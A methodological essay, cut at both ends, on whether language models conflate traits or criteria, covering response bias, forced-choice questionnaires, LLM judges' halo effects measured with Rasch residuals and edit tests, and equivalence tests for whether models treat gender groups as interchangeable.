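In the invented example from the section on factor models, HTMT was 0.46 for the employees and 0.93 for the language model. If the language model portrays the two traits with the same correlation as the employees, 0.46, a bias share of 0.87 would be enough to produce its HTMT, since 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.46 = 0.93.

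Bias can also hide a merger. If one scale is entirely forward-keyed and the other entirely reverse-keyed, the bias pushes their scores in opposite directions after the researcher recodes the reverse-keyed answers. The HTMT ratio is then (1 − π)φ − π. With a bias share of one half, two identical traits would have a ratio of zero.

Balanced keying solves the problem for unrelated traits. After recoding, the bias raises scores on half the items and lowers them on the other half, so it cancels out of the correlations between scales and HTMT is zero. But the bias doesn't fully cancel within a scale, because no item is paired with itself. The average covariance between items in a scale of n items is σ²_θ − σ²_b/(n − 1), which is too low and inflates HTMT when the traits are correlated. With ten items per scale, a bias share of 0.85 and a true correlation of 0.46, HTMT would be 1.24.

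When bias is strong and the scales are short, balanced items are necessary but HTMT is the wrong statistic. A researcher can instead fit a factor model with an extra factor for bias and test the correlation between the two trait factors. The bias factor raises the answers to all items regardless of keying, so without reverse-keyed items it would be hard to distinguish from a general trait.

### Designs that separate the two explanations

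Balanced keys control for a habit of agreeing or disagreeing, but not for social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A respondent who wants to look good will agree with "I finish my tasks on time" and disagree with "I often leave work unfinished", just as a diligent one would. In the equation, this tendency is part of the trait. It can also make diligence and helpfulness scores rise together, because both traits are desirable.

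Contreras's questionnaire for language models illustrates this limit. About half of its items are reverse-keyed, and the models answered each item in a separate conversation. The broadest factor still combined almost every kind of behaviour, and Contreras describes it as a "good assistant" factor. Neither a habit of agreeing nor the influence of earlier answers can easily explain it.

Meyer and colleagues found strong bias even in fresh conversations, where earlier answers can't influence later ones. Reversing the order of the options for every item didn't remove the bias either. They suggest reversing the scale for only half of the items, which might separate trait from bias without rewording any items, but they haven't tested this.

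The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Meyer and colleagues found that some models lean towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, which counts against the idea that training simply makes models agreeable. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise reports that some models strongly favoured yes on yes-or-no questions and others no. Researchers can estimate this bias by giving the model a question without content, then correct its other answers for it.

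*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) uses a different correction that doesn't need reverse-keyed items. Ten open models rated over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, concrete or moral each word is, five times per word. Because every model rated the same words, the researchers could split each rating into the consensus about the word, the model's general tendency to rate high or low, the model's particular response to that word, and noise. The particular responses made up 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for associations with gender. Models therefore differ in more than their bias toward high or low ratings.

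A model's distinctive ratings on one scale were also easier to predict from its own ratings on the other 13 scales than from other models' ratings. A study of conflation could use this pattern to find cases to investigate. For example, if a model consistently rates the same words as both more moral and more pleasant than other models do, it might be mixing up the two qualities.

#### Forced choice

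In a forced-choice question, respondents pick which of two statements describes them better, so they can't agree with everything. If the statements are equally desirable, wanting to make a good impression gives them no reason to prefer either one. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built 30 such pairs from 60 Big Five statements and tested nine models on 50 personas with known trait levels. The models answered once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to make a really good impression.

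With ordinary ratings, the second instruction significantly changed the scores in all 45 combinations of model and trait, always in the desirable direction. With forced choice, it did so in only 4 of the 45. The forced-choice scores matched the personas' true trait levels less well than the ordinary ratings did, though most correlations were still at least 0.50. Part of this loss may occur because 60 ratings contain more information than 30 choices. The instruction to impress was a deliberate stress test, so the experiment doesn't show how far models distort their answers without such an instruction.

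Testing for a merger with forced-choice answers requires a suitable statistical model. If we only count how often a respondent chooses each trait, the counts add up to the same total for every respondent, so a gain for one trait is a loss for another. With two traits, the counts would correlate at exactly −1 even if respondents couldn't tell the traits apart. Okada and colleagues avoid this by assigning each statement an unobserved appeal that depends on the respondent's traits, and modelling each choice as the difference in appeal between two statements.

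A simpler use of the format is to describe a persona as diligent and unhelpful, then have the model choose between a statement about diligence and one about helpfulness. A model that separates the traits will choose the diligence statement for this persona and the helpfulness statement for a persona who is helpful and lazy. A model that has merged them has no basis for choosing. The researcher should also swap the positions of the statements, because a preference for the left-hand option is also a response bias.

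#### Behavioural tasks

Observing what a model does avoids relying on its descriptions of itself, but its biases can still affect the results. If option B is always the risky one in a series of gambles, a model that tends to choose the letter B will look like a risk-taker. Meyer and colleagues found that bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality questionnaire, and that consistency across balanced choice tasks fell to about zero or below.

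Questionnaire scores may also be poor predictors of a model's behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' self-reported traits with their behaviour on tasks involving risk-taking, social bias, honesty and conformity. About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable raised its agreeableness score but had almost no effect on how often it gave in to a user's opinion. The largest Qwen model reached 82% in the expected direction, so the link may be stronger in more capable models.

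A questionnaire provides only limited evidence about how a model will act. A model that merges two traits when it describes itself may keep them apart when it acts, and the reverse is also possible. Someone who wants to use a model to screen job applications should therefore test for conflation in its ratings of applications.

#### Checking for fixed answers first

Clinical psychologists check whether a patient has answered a questionnaire meaningfully before interpreting the scores. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) applied this practice to 20 models that answered 524 test items and then decided whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Four models failed. One kept 97% of its wrong answers, so its decisions were almost useless for judging whether an answer was right.

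Cacioli tested the method on eight simulated ways of answering, such as keeping every answer or deciding at random. It flagged the extreme ones but passed a respondent that kept a random 80% of its answers, so a check like this can miss a moderate habit. Someone studying conflation could similarly simulate respondents that answer only from habit and calculate how much overlap they produce on the same questionnaire.

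### Conditioning a model on trait scores

If models merge traits because they lack the concepts, giving them better information about each respondent shouldn't help much. Milano and Marocco provide some evidence on this in *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026). They trained a small add-on for two small open models that feeds in a person's Big Five scores as numbers, leaving the original parameters unchanged. They trained it on 15,775 people's answers to 30 items of a 50-item questionnaire. The conditioned models then simulated a population answering the other 20 items and a second questionnaire with different wording.

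For the smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the average congruence with the human factors (Tucker's coefficient, with a maximum of 1) was:

| Information about the respondent | 20 held-out items | Second questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Trait levels described in the prompt (better format) | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Trained add-on | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Two random halves of the human sample | 0.99 | 0.98 |

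A Llama model with 8 billion parameters did about as well with the add-on, at 0.87 and 0.80. Much, but not all, of the human structure therefore still appeared in the held-out items. Neuroticism was the weakest factor on those items, at 0.74 to 0.76.

The original models' knowledge of language was essential. When Milano and Marocco replaced the language model with a simple network that received a numerical summary of each item's text, congruence on the held-out items fell to 0.40. This suggests that even a small model has learned much about which statements go with which trait, and that poor results from persona prompts don't prove that a model lacks the concept. Larger models follow persona descriptions better than these two, so training may offer them less of an advantage.

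Congruence leaves out the correlations between factors, so Milano and Marocco compared those separately. The simulated population reproduced the pattern of the correlations but not their sizes, and the overall discrepancy was more than three times as large as between two halves of the human sample. The comparison is also partly circular because Milano and Marocco drew the simulated respondents' trait scores from a distribution with the human correlations built in. The experiment shows that the models can largely preserve a separation between traits they are given, but not that they would separate the traits unaided.

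Some overlap between desirable traits remained even with this help. The researchers gave the simulated respondents a questionnaire on grit, which was not part of the training, and compared them with 4,029 people who had answered the same items. Grit correlated with conscientiousness about equally in both groups (0.54 and 0.56), but its correlation with openness was 0.37 among the simulated respondents and only 0.08 among people.

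### What would still count as conflation?

If the overlap disappears when the items are balanced, or when each item is asked in its own conversation, it came from a habit of answering. Such overlap can still mislead a survey researcher, but it isn't evidence that the model confuses particular concepts.

The excess correlation between grit and openness is harder to classify. If the model infers from a persona's curiosity that the persona is also persevering, and does so more strongly than the human data support, it is responding to the content of the statements and conflating the traits in the everyday sense. If it is only choosing flattering answers, the excess correlation should shrink when the statements are equally desirable, and other pairs of desirable traits should show a similar excess.

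The best evidence of conflation would be two specific traits overlapping more than they do in the human reference, after the factor model has accounted for bias. The overlap should persist when the prompt states both trait levels, so that the language model doesn't have to infer either one. The language model should also fail the forced-choice test by choosing the statement about helpfulness as often for the diligent, unhelpful persona as for the lazy, helpful one.

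## Do models used as judges confuse the criteria they score?

Many developers use a language model, usually called the judge, to score other models' writing on several criteria, such as accuracy, relevance and style. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes three uses for these scores: comparing models, improving them through training, and labelling data. If a judge confuses accuracy with style, a leaderboard may rank a model as accurate because it writes fluently, and a model trained on the accuracy scores may learn to write smoothly instead of getting the facts right.

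Judges are easier to study than models that answer questionnaires, because each row of data is a text. The variation therefore comes from the texts rather than from the model's guesses about a persona, and people can rate the same texts for comparison. The criteria still need clear definitions. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how three papers asked judges to rate fluency in SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. One paper used the definition given to the human raters, one used its own, and one gave none. If the prompt doesn't define fluency, a judge that confuses it with relevance may have been badly instructed.

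### Why correlated scores don't prove a halo

Halo occurs when a general impression of a text, or one striking quality, influences the marks on other criteria. The marks then rise and fall together, but this also happens when writers who are good at one thing are good at others.

Suppose a judge's marks for style and argument correlate at 0.8. If the two qualities correlate at 0.75 in the essays themselves, a halo effect can explain little of the correlation in the marks. If someone had chosen the essays so that style and argument were unrelated, nearly all of that correlation would come from the judge.

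One way to remove the effect of real quality is a many-facet Rasch model, which extends the item response models used for exams by adding the rater. In a simplified form, it is

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − α − δ − τ_k

Here P_k is the probability that a judge gives mark k, and P_(k−1) is the probability that the judge gives mark k−1. θ is the quality of the text, α is the severity of the judge, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, and τ_k is the difficulty of reaching mark k from mark k−1. Because every judge marks the same texts on the same criteria, a statistician can estimate these quantities separately.

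The fitted model predicts an average mark for each combination of text, judge and criterion. Suppose it predicts 3.1 for organisation, 3.4 for style and 2.9 for argument, and the judge gives 4 for all three. The residuals (actual marks minus predicted marks) are +0.9, +0.6 and +1.1. If a judge's residuals on different criteria tend to be positive together on some texts and negative together on others, the judge is marking each text up or down as a whole, by an amount that the text's quality and the judge's severity don't explain. This is a halo effect, and the average correlation between the residuals measures it.

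This measure can't detect a halo effect that all the judges share. If they all overrate the arguments of elegant essays, the Rasch model treats the shared impression as part of θ, the quality of the text, so it doesn't appear in the residuals. Residual halo is therefore evidence only of how a judge differs from the rest of the panel.

### An audit of essay marking

*LLM Judges as Raters*, a study from August 2026, applied this method to 12 models from four providers. The study was pre-registered, so its hypotheses and decision rules were fixed before data collection. The models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five criteria, and 1,400 English essays from ASAP, an American collection. They marked each essay three times. Two trained human raters had also marked each English essay.

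The judges differed widely in severity. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below. The gap between them is 2.72 logits on the Rasch scale, so for the same essay and criterion, Llama's odds of giving the higher of two adjacent marks were about 15 (e^2.72) times Claude's. All 12 judges still correlated about equally well with the human marks, at 0.47 to 0.56, because shifting every mark by a constant doesn't change a correlation.

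The halo results are harder to interpret. In the pre-registered comparison, the judges' residuals on the Portuguese essays correlated at 0.26 on average, against 0.15 for the trained raters on English essays. That was just enough to meet the criterion, which required a gap of more than 0.10. But the two groups had marked different essays on different criteria. In a follow-up, the 11 judges that were still available marked two of the English essay sets on the same criteria as the human raters, and a single Rasch model for each set covered both groups. The result reversed:

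| Residual halo | Judges (range) | Judges (median) | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| English set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The audit found no credible evidence of more halo in the judges than in trained people, but it does not settle the question. The blind spot described above is a reason for caution, because with 11 models and two people on the panel, the estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflects the models' scores. If a person thinks an essay is better than those scores suggest, their residuals will be positive on every criterion, which looks like halo. When the Rasch model included only the two human raters, their residual halo was much lower, between 0 and 0.26. The follow-up may therefore overstate the halo in people's scores.

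A smaller experiment gives better evidence that judges have some halo. Six of the cheaper judges marked 125 essays again, with a separate request for each criterion instead of one request for all five. The median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six judges. The essays were the same, so their real qualities can't explain the change. Marking all the criteria together made the marks more alike, perhaps because of a general impression of the essay or a tendency to repeat a number the judge has just written, as in the single-prompt questionnaires of the Lithuanian survey.

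### Changing one property at a time

A more direct test is to edit the text being judged. Suppose a judge gives a short biography 4 for accuracy and 4 for style. A researcher then replaces a correct date with a wrong one and changes nothing else. Only the accuracy mark should fall. If the style mark also falls to 3, and this happens consistently across many biographies, the judge's style marks depend partly on accuracy.

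This is stronger evidence than a correlation because each original text serves as the control for its edited version. It doesn't matter whether accurate writers also tend to write with good style, and a judge's constant severity cancels out when the researcher subtracts one version's mark from the other's. Unlike a correlation, the edits also show the direction of the influence. For example, factual errors might lower the style mark even if clumsy sentences don't affect the accuracy mark.

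*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used edits of this kind to test whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. For example, if the claim is that a drug may relieve pain in adults, changing "adults" to "all patients" widens its scope, and changing "may relieve" to "relieves" increases its strength. Other edits changed only the formatting, formality or clause order, and should not affect the verdict. One language model wrote the edits and another checked them. Three people then decided whether each edit made the claim go further, and the study kept only the edits that at least two of them said had the intended effect.

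Chen and colleagues measure a judge's invariance, S, which is the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that shouldn't matter, and its sensitivity, R, which is the share that change after an edit that should matter. A judge that gives every claim the same verdict has an S of 1 but an R of 0. Across seven judges, S averaged 0.945 and R averaged only 0.319.

| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
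|---|---|
| Scope: extend to another domain | 44.5% |
| Scope: strengthen a quantifier | 44.5% |
| Scope: turn one observation into a general property | 35.8% |
| Scope: widen the population | 29.9% |
| Strength: remove the conditions of the finding | 37.9% |
| Strength: add an intensifier | 23.5% |
| Strength: remove a hedge | 21.0% |
| Control: reorder clauses | 8.4% |
| Control: change the level of formality | 5.3% |
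| Control: change the formatting | 2.9% |

All seven judges were more sensitive to scope than to strength, by 12 percentage points on average. The exception among the strength edits was removing conditions, which changed more verdicts than widening the population did. That edit arguably belongs with scope, since a finding without its conditions appears to cover more situations. Reclassifying it would increase the gap to about 16 points.

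The low sensitivity partly depends on how the study defined a verdict. Chen and colleagues used a cutoff to turn the judges' graded scores into verdicts, so a judge that lowered its score slightly without crossing the cutoff counted as missing the edit. The human annotators also compared the two versions side by side, which makes a missing "may" easy to spot. People who saw only one version at a time might miss many of these edits too.

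The judges also scored only one criterion. A judge that gives "may relieve" and "relieves" the same verdict conflates, in the everyday sense, two claims that the annotators separate, but this isn't a halo. To test for a halo, a researcher would have to edit each property in turn and record the judge's scores on all the criteria, including the scores that shouldn't change.

### Does the overall verdict follow from the criteria?

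Many judges also give an overall verdict, which users may assume reflects the listed criteria. To check this, researchers can run a regression that predicts the overall verdict o from the scores f₁ to f₅ on five criteria:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

R² is the share of the variation in verdicts that the scores explain. A second version of the regression adds squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines them in a more complicated way. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values.

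*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) reports that this figure ranges from 0.10 to 0.74 and interprets the unexplained share as implicit bias. The numbers come from an earlier paper, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), which examined four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. For each request, a judge compares a model's answer with a baseline answer. The criteria were correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style.

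| Judge | Schematic adherence (R²) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39 to 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10 to 0.13 |

All of these judges are old by the standards of late 2026. A low R² can also occur without bias. The judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion should matter for the task, but the regression uses the same weights for every task. Suppose a judge bases its verdict entirely on correctness for half of the tasks and entirely on style for the other half. If the two scores are uncorrelated and vary equally, R² is only 0.5, even though the criteria fully determine every verdict. Random noise in the verdicts also lowers R², and missing answers may too, because the analysis recorded them as "no preference". DeepSeek-R1-32B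 failed to give a usable answer in 8% to 40% of cases, depending on the setup, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o-mini.

A high R² doesn't show that the judge distinguishes the criteria, either. Schematic adherence measures whether the verdict follows from the criterion scores, so a judge that gave the same mark for all five criteria and for the overall verdict would have an R² of 1.

Feuer and colleagues looked for such a merger separately. They found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria and concluded that the criteria had collapsed into little more than one factor. But the answers came from models of very unequal ability, ranging from OPT-125M, a tiny 2022 model, to GPT-4. A good judge would also rate GPT-4 as more correct, more complete and better written than OPT-125M. The study had no human marks for the same answers, so we can't tell how much of the correlation exceeds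 what a good judge would produce.

The judge's instructions mixed the criteria too. They said that "short answers typically score higher on correctness" and repeated this for conciseness. They also counted following the user's style instructions as part of correctness. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the judge following its instructions.

Feuer and colleagues tested scoring each criterion in a separate request. The scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same, which they take as evidence that scoring all the criteria at once did not cause the problem. However, the correlations between criteria could still have changed while the ranking stayed stable. In the essay audit, separate requests halved the residual halo.

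### Reversing the scale

A judge may also have a response bias, such as a tendency to give a 4 regardless of the text. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by reversing the scale. The judge scored a text twice using the same criteria, first with 5 meaning excellent and then with 1 meaning excellent. Subtracting the second score from 6 converts it to the original scale, so the two scores should then match if the judge follows the meaning of the scale.

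Judges don't always repeat their marks even when nothing changes, so Kim and colleagues also ran the original scale twice. The effect of reversal is the agreement between those two runs minus the agreement between the original and reversed scales. On SummEval, Gemma 4 31B gave the same mark 98% of the time when the scale stayed the same and 81% when it was reversed, a drop of 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4 had almost the same agreement after reversal, 82%, but its agreement on the unchanged scale was only 86%, so the drop was 4 points. The largest drop was 25 points, for GPT-4o-mini.

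Reversal reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and by more than 2 points in 30 of them. On SummEval, consistency, which the judge can check against the source article, lost the least agreement for six of the seven judges. Coherence and relevance, which require a more general judgement, lost more. Kim and colleagues suggest that criteria are more robust when the judge can check them against something external, though they note exceptions such as safety.

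The test shows that the numbers influence the marks, but not that the judge confuses one criterion with another. The judge may only be reverting to the usual convention that 5 is good. Reversing the scale could still help explain a suspected halo. In the trait-and-bias model of the previous section, a preference for high numbers raises a mark on the normal scale and lowers it, after conversion, on the reversed one. A researcher could correlate coherence marks from the normal scale with relevance marks from the reversed scale. If this correlation were much lower than the one found when both criteria used the same scale, the preference for high numbers would be the likely cause of the overlap. Kim and colleagues' SummEval data should already allow this comparison.

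Averaging the marks from the two scales usually improved agreement with human ratings slightly. But averaging two runs on the same scale also reduces noise, and the mixed-scale average did not clearly beat both same-scale averages in any of 20 comparisons. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the two biases cancel out.

### What users can conclude from the scores

A judge's average score can be used to rank texts roughly if it agrees with human marks on similar texts. Agreement with an existing benchmark is weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues found that a simple predictor using only surface features, such as length, could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets used to validate judges.

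Differences between a text's scores deserve much less trust than the average. Suppose a writing tool tells a student that her style is a point behind her argument. If both scores vary equally, have the same reliability ρ, and correlate at r, the reliability of the difference between them is

(ρ − r) / (1 − r)

If two scores each have a reliability of 0.90 and their correlation is 0.50, the difference between them has a reliability of 0.80. If the correlation rises to 0.85, the reliability of the difference falls to 0.33, so two-thirds of the variation in the differences is noise. Whether the overlap comes from a halo effect or from students who really are good at both, the tool has little basis for telling this student to work on her style.

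Users also can't treat a score as an absolute standard without checking it against human marks. In the essay audit, one cheap judge, Amazon's Nova Lite, marked so harshly that 56% of all the essays failed a 600-point threshold they had passed under human marking. Adjusting for its average severity, using 100 human-marked essays, reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed when they should have failed. The adjustment also has to be repeated for each new model version, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did.

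Adjusting for severity does not remove a halo effect, because it shifts all the scores by the same amount. Anyone who relies on the separate scores, especially as rewards in training, should request each criterion separately and test the judge on texts edited to change only one property. If adding factual errors lowers the style score as much as the accuracy score, the judge is not distinguishing style from accuracy.

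## Can a test show that a model treats groups as interchangeable?

A language model can distinguish diligence from helpfulness and still make no distinction between men and women. Invariance tests can't detect this, even though they compare groups, because a model that ignores gender passes them just as easily as one that portrays men and women differently but measures both equally well.

Suppose a researcher describes 300 employees to a model, half as men and half as women, with otherwise similar profiles. If the model ignores gender, the answers of the simulated men and women are two random samples from one distribution, so their loadings, intercepts and noise are equal. As long as the factor model fits the answers, the two groups will pass the test at every level of invariance, apart from chance rejections. Testing the metric, scalar and strict constraints at the 5% level gives about a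 14% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³).

### Why a pass is ambiguous

When loadings are equal, the gap between simulated women and men in the expected answer to an item is

gap = (α_w − α_m) + λ(κ_w − κ_m)

Here α is the item's intercept for each group, λ is its loading, and κ is the group's average on the factor. A difference in α means that the item works differently for the two groups, while a difference in κ means that the model portrays one group as having more of the trait. Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts but lets the averages differ by any amount, whereas a model that ignores gender has equal intercepts and equal averages.

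| Model's response to the label | Gap in average trait | Scalar invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | None | Passes |
| Portrays one group as higher on the trait | Yes | Passes |
| Answers particular items differently | Possibly | Fails |

A researcher can narrow this down with tests beyond the standard levels. Jiang and colleagues list tests of whether the groups have equal factor variances, covariances and averages, and a model that treats the groups as interchangeable should pass those too. If the averages differ, the model is responding to the label, but if the difference isn't significant, the sample may just be too small to detect it.

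### Simulated men and women

To find out whether simulated answers could help psychologists develop questionnaires, Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, had GPT-4o-mini answer four questionnaires, playing about 300 British people for each. Each person had a stated age, gender and, in three of the studies, ethnicity. The team treated invariance across gender as a condition for comparing simulated demographic groups. But if the model passes the invariance test because it ignores gender, a comparison of simulated men and women will find no difference, even if real men and women differ.

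One questionnaire had 25 items about people's confidence with information technology. The comparative fit index (CFI) for 153 simulated men and 178 simulated women was:

| Level | CFI | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.954 | |
| Metric | 0.953 | −0.001 |
| Scalar | 0.932 | −0.021 |
| Strict | 0.931 | −0.001 |

The drop at the scalar step is twice the study's limit of 0.01, so the questionnaire failed this step by the study's own rule. The chi-square statistic rose by roughly 273 for 19 added constraints, where a rise above 30.1 is significant at the 5% level. Simulated men and women with the same confidence therefore had different expected answers to some items. Cipriani and colleagues describe the evidence for scalar invariance as limited, yet they count their hypothesis as supported and report full invariance across gender in their abstract.

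The failure suggests that GPT-4o-mini did not conflate men and women, because the intercepts would have been equal if it had ignored gender. The prompts for this questionnaire contained only age and gender, so the only other possible source of the difference is an age imbalance between the men and the women.

Two new questionnaires, on shame about using AI and on anxiety about AI, passed every level, and the CFI never fell by more than 0.003 in one step. These passes are ambiguous because the fit indices would look the same whether GPT-4o-mini portrayed women as more anxious than men while using the items in the same way for both, or simply ignored gender. The remaining questionnaire, on climate change, failed badly at the scalar step, but its factor model had fitted poorly from the start.

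Cipriani and colleagues acknowledge the objection that their rows are repeated draws from one model, so differences between rows don't reflect differences between people. This is a serious problem for conclusions about people, but it matters less here because the question is whether the label changes the distribution the model draws from.

### Testing for sameness

To show that a label makes no important difference, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The primer *Equivalence Tests* describes the usual version, which consists of two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. The first test's hypothesis is that the true difference is at or above the positive margin, and the second's is that it is at or below the negative margin. The researcher concludes that the groups are practically the same only after rejecting both hypotheses.

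Suppose changing "man" to "woman" in a set of profiles raises a model's answers by 0.06 standard deviations on average, with a standard error of 0.04, and the equivalence margin is 0.2 in either direction. The estimate is 0.14, or 3.5 standard errors, below the upper margin and 0.26, or 6.5 standard errors, above the lower margin. Both distances exceed 1.645 standard errors, the critical value for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the data support an average shift smaller than 0.2 in either direction.

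The 90% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion, since it runs from −0.01 to 0.13, entirely inside the range from −0.2 to 0.2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests is one-sided with a 5% error rate. Using two tests doesn't raise the overall error rate, because both must succeed.

Whether a shift differs from zero and whether it is negligible are separate questions, so four results are possible:

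| Shift | Standard error | 90% interval | Differs from zero? | Within ±0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.13 | Not shown | Yes |
| 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 to 0.08 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.06 | 0.15 | −0.19 to 0.31 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.41 to 0.57 | Yes | No |

If the standard error is 0.01, the model reliably responds to gender, but by a negligible amount; if it is 0.15, the result is inconclusive.

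The result depends on the margin as well as the data. With a margin of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the worked example would fail, because the estimate is only one standard error below 0.1. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) also used a margin of about 0.2 standard deviations (3 points on a 100-point scale for translation quality), partly because raters typically disagree by more than that. It also reported results for wider margins so that readers could apply their own.

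To detect conflation, the margin also has to be smaller than the group difference that the model should reproduce from the reference. If real men and women differ by 0.15 standard deviations on some trait, a model that reproduces the gap perfectly will pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 and appear to treat the two groups as interchangeable.

Showing that two groups differ by less than a small margin takes a lot of data. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) tested whether an audio detector is equally accurate for male and female speakers, with a margin of 2 percentage points and a 99% interval. According to the paper, even a random split into two halves of 1,280 samples can produce an interval too wide to pass. For a detector that is right 95% of the time, the interval would extend about 2.2 points to either side of the measured difference, so the test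 would fail even if both halves had the same accuracy.

### Equivalence tests of invariance

Researchers can also apply this logic to invariance itself. Jiang and colleagues explain a proposal by Yuan and Chan, in which the null hypothesis is that the equality constraints cause more misfit than the researcher can tolerate. The researcher sets the limit using the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), an index of misfit per degree of freedom for which 0.05 conventionally marks a close fit. For N respondents in m groups, a limit of RMSEA₀ corresponds to

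δ₀ = (N − m) × df × RMSEA₀² / m

where df is the number of degrees of freedom that the constraints add. If the true misfit were exactly at the limit, the rise in chi-square would follow a noncentral chi-square distribution, which the value δ₀ shifts upwards. Only a rise in the lowest 5% of that distribution supports invariance.

The information technology questionnaire had 331 simulated respondents, two groups and 19 degrees of freedom at the scalar step. With a limit of 0.05, δ₀ is 7.8, and chi-square would have to rise by less than about 15 to support invariance. The ordinary test allows a rise of up to 30.1, so a rise of 22 would pass it but would be too large to show that the intercepts are practically equal. The actual rise was about 273, which fails both tests.

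*Evaluating Equivalence Testing Methods for Measurement Invariance* (2020) compared the equivalence test with the chi-square difference test and the change in fit indices. Only the equivalence test kept its error rate below the intended level, but it needed larger samples to have adequate power. A language model can easily supply larger samples, and Jiang and colleagues provide a free software package, equaltestMI, that runs the tests. Some researchers want to stop using equivalence testing to judge the overall fit of these statistical models, and *A Note on Comparing Equivalence Testing with Conventional Criteria* responds to them.

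A successful equivalence test of invariance shows only that the items work in practically the same way for both groups. To show that a model treats the groups as interchangeable, a researcher also has to show that the factor means, variances and covariances are practically equal.

### Swapping one fact in a profile

The profile swaps by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė test sensitivity to group labels more directly, because each persona serves as its own control. Besides job role and gender, the two researchers swapped education. The shifts are in standard deviations of the human answers, averaged over 12 scales:

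| Fact changed | Average shift, 37 models | Range across models | Difference among employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.49 | 0.18 to 0.98 | 0.46 |
| University or secondary education | 0.33 | 0.14 to 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Woman or man | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.15 | None significant |

In all 37 models, changing the role or the education in a profile moved the answers more than changing the gender did. This makes a small gender shift easier to interpret, because if the profiles had little influence on the answers overall, the role and education swaps would have had little effect too.

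Judged against the employees' answers, treating men and women almost alike is not an error, but those answers are an imprecise standard. With about 63 men and 200 women, the standard error of a human gender difference on one scale is about 0.14, so a 90% interval extends 0.24 to either side. The employees' own data would therefore fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2, even if the men and women had identical averages. The employees' answers are an even weaker standard for education, since that comparison depends on 15 people with secondary education, and none of the 12 differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

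The close match on role, 0.49 against 0.46, also deserves some caution because it is an average over models, and individual models were far off. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite raised the contextual performance of managers by 1.38 standard deviations, against a human difference of 0.64. The model and human figures also measure slightly different things. A swap changes only the role, but real managers may also differ from other employees in age, education and experience. If those differences explain part of the human gap, a model that produces the whole gap from the role alone is exaggerating the effect of being a manager.

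*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes an equivalence test to check whether the model's effect matches the human effect, and suggests a margin of 0.05 for standardised effects. The Lithuanian survey, with 263 people, is far too small for a margin this narrow. Even if the model's effect were known exactly and matched the human estimate perfectly, the test would need over 4,000 people, split equally between the two groups.

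Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also measured the effect of the swaps by dividing the average shift by the spread of the shifts across personas. Random variation between runs produces a ratio of about 0.09. For gender, seven models stayed below that, but 20 exceeded 0.15, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.40. Its average shift was only 0.10 human standard deviations, but the ratio is high because the shift was similar for most personas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does respond to gender, but it would still pass as practically indifferent under a margin of 0.2 if the estimate were precise enough.

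### Did the trait move, or only some items?

The Lithuanian shifts are changes in scale scores, so a shift of 0.49 may mean either that the models portray managers as having more of each trait or that they treat a few items as typical of managers. Scores remain comparable between the simulated groups only in the first case.

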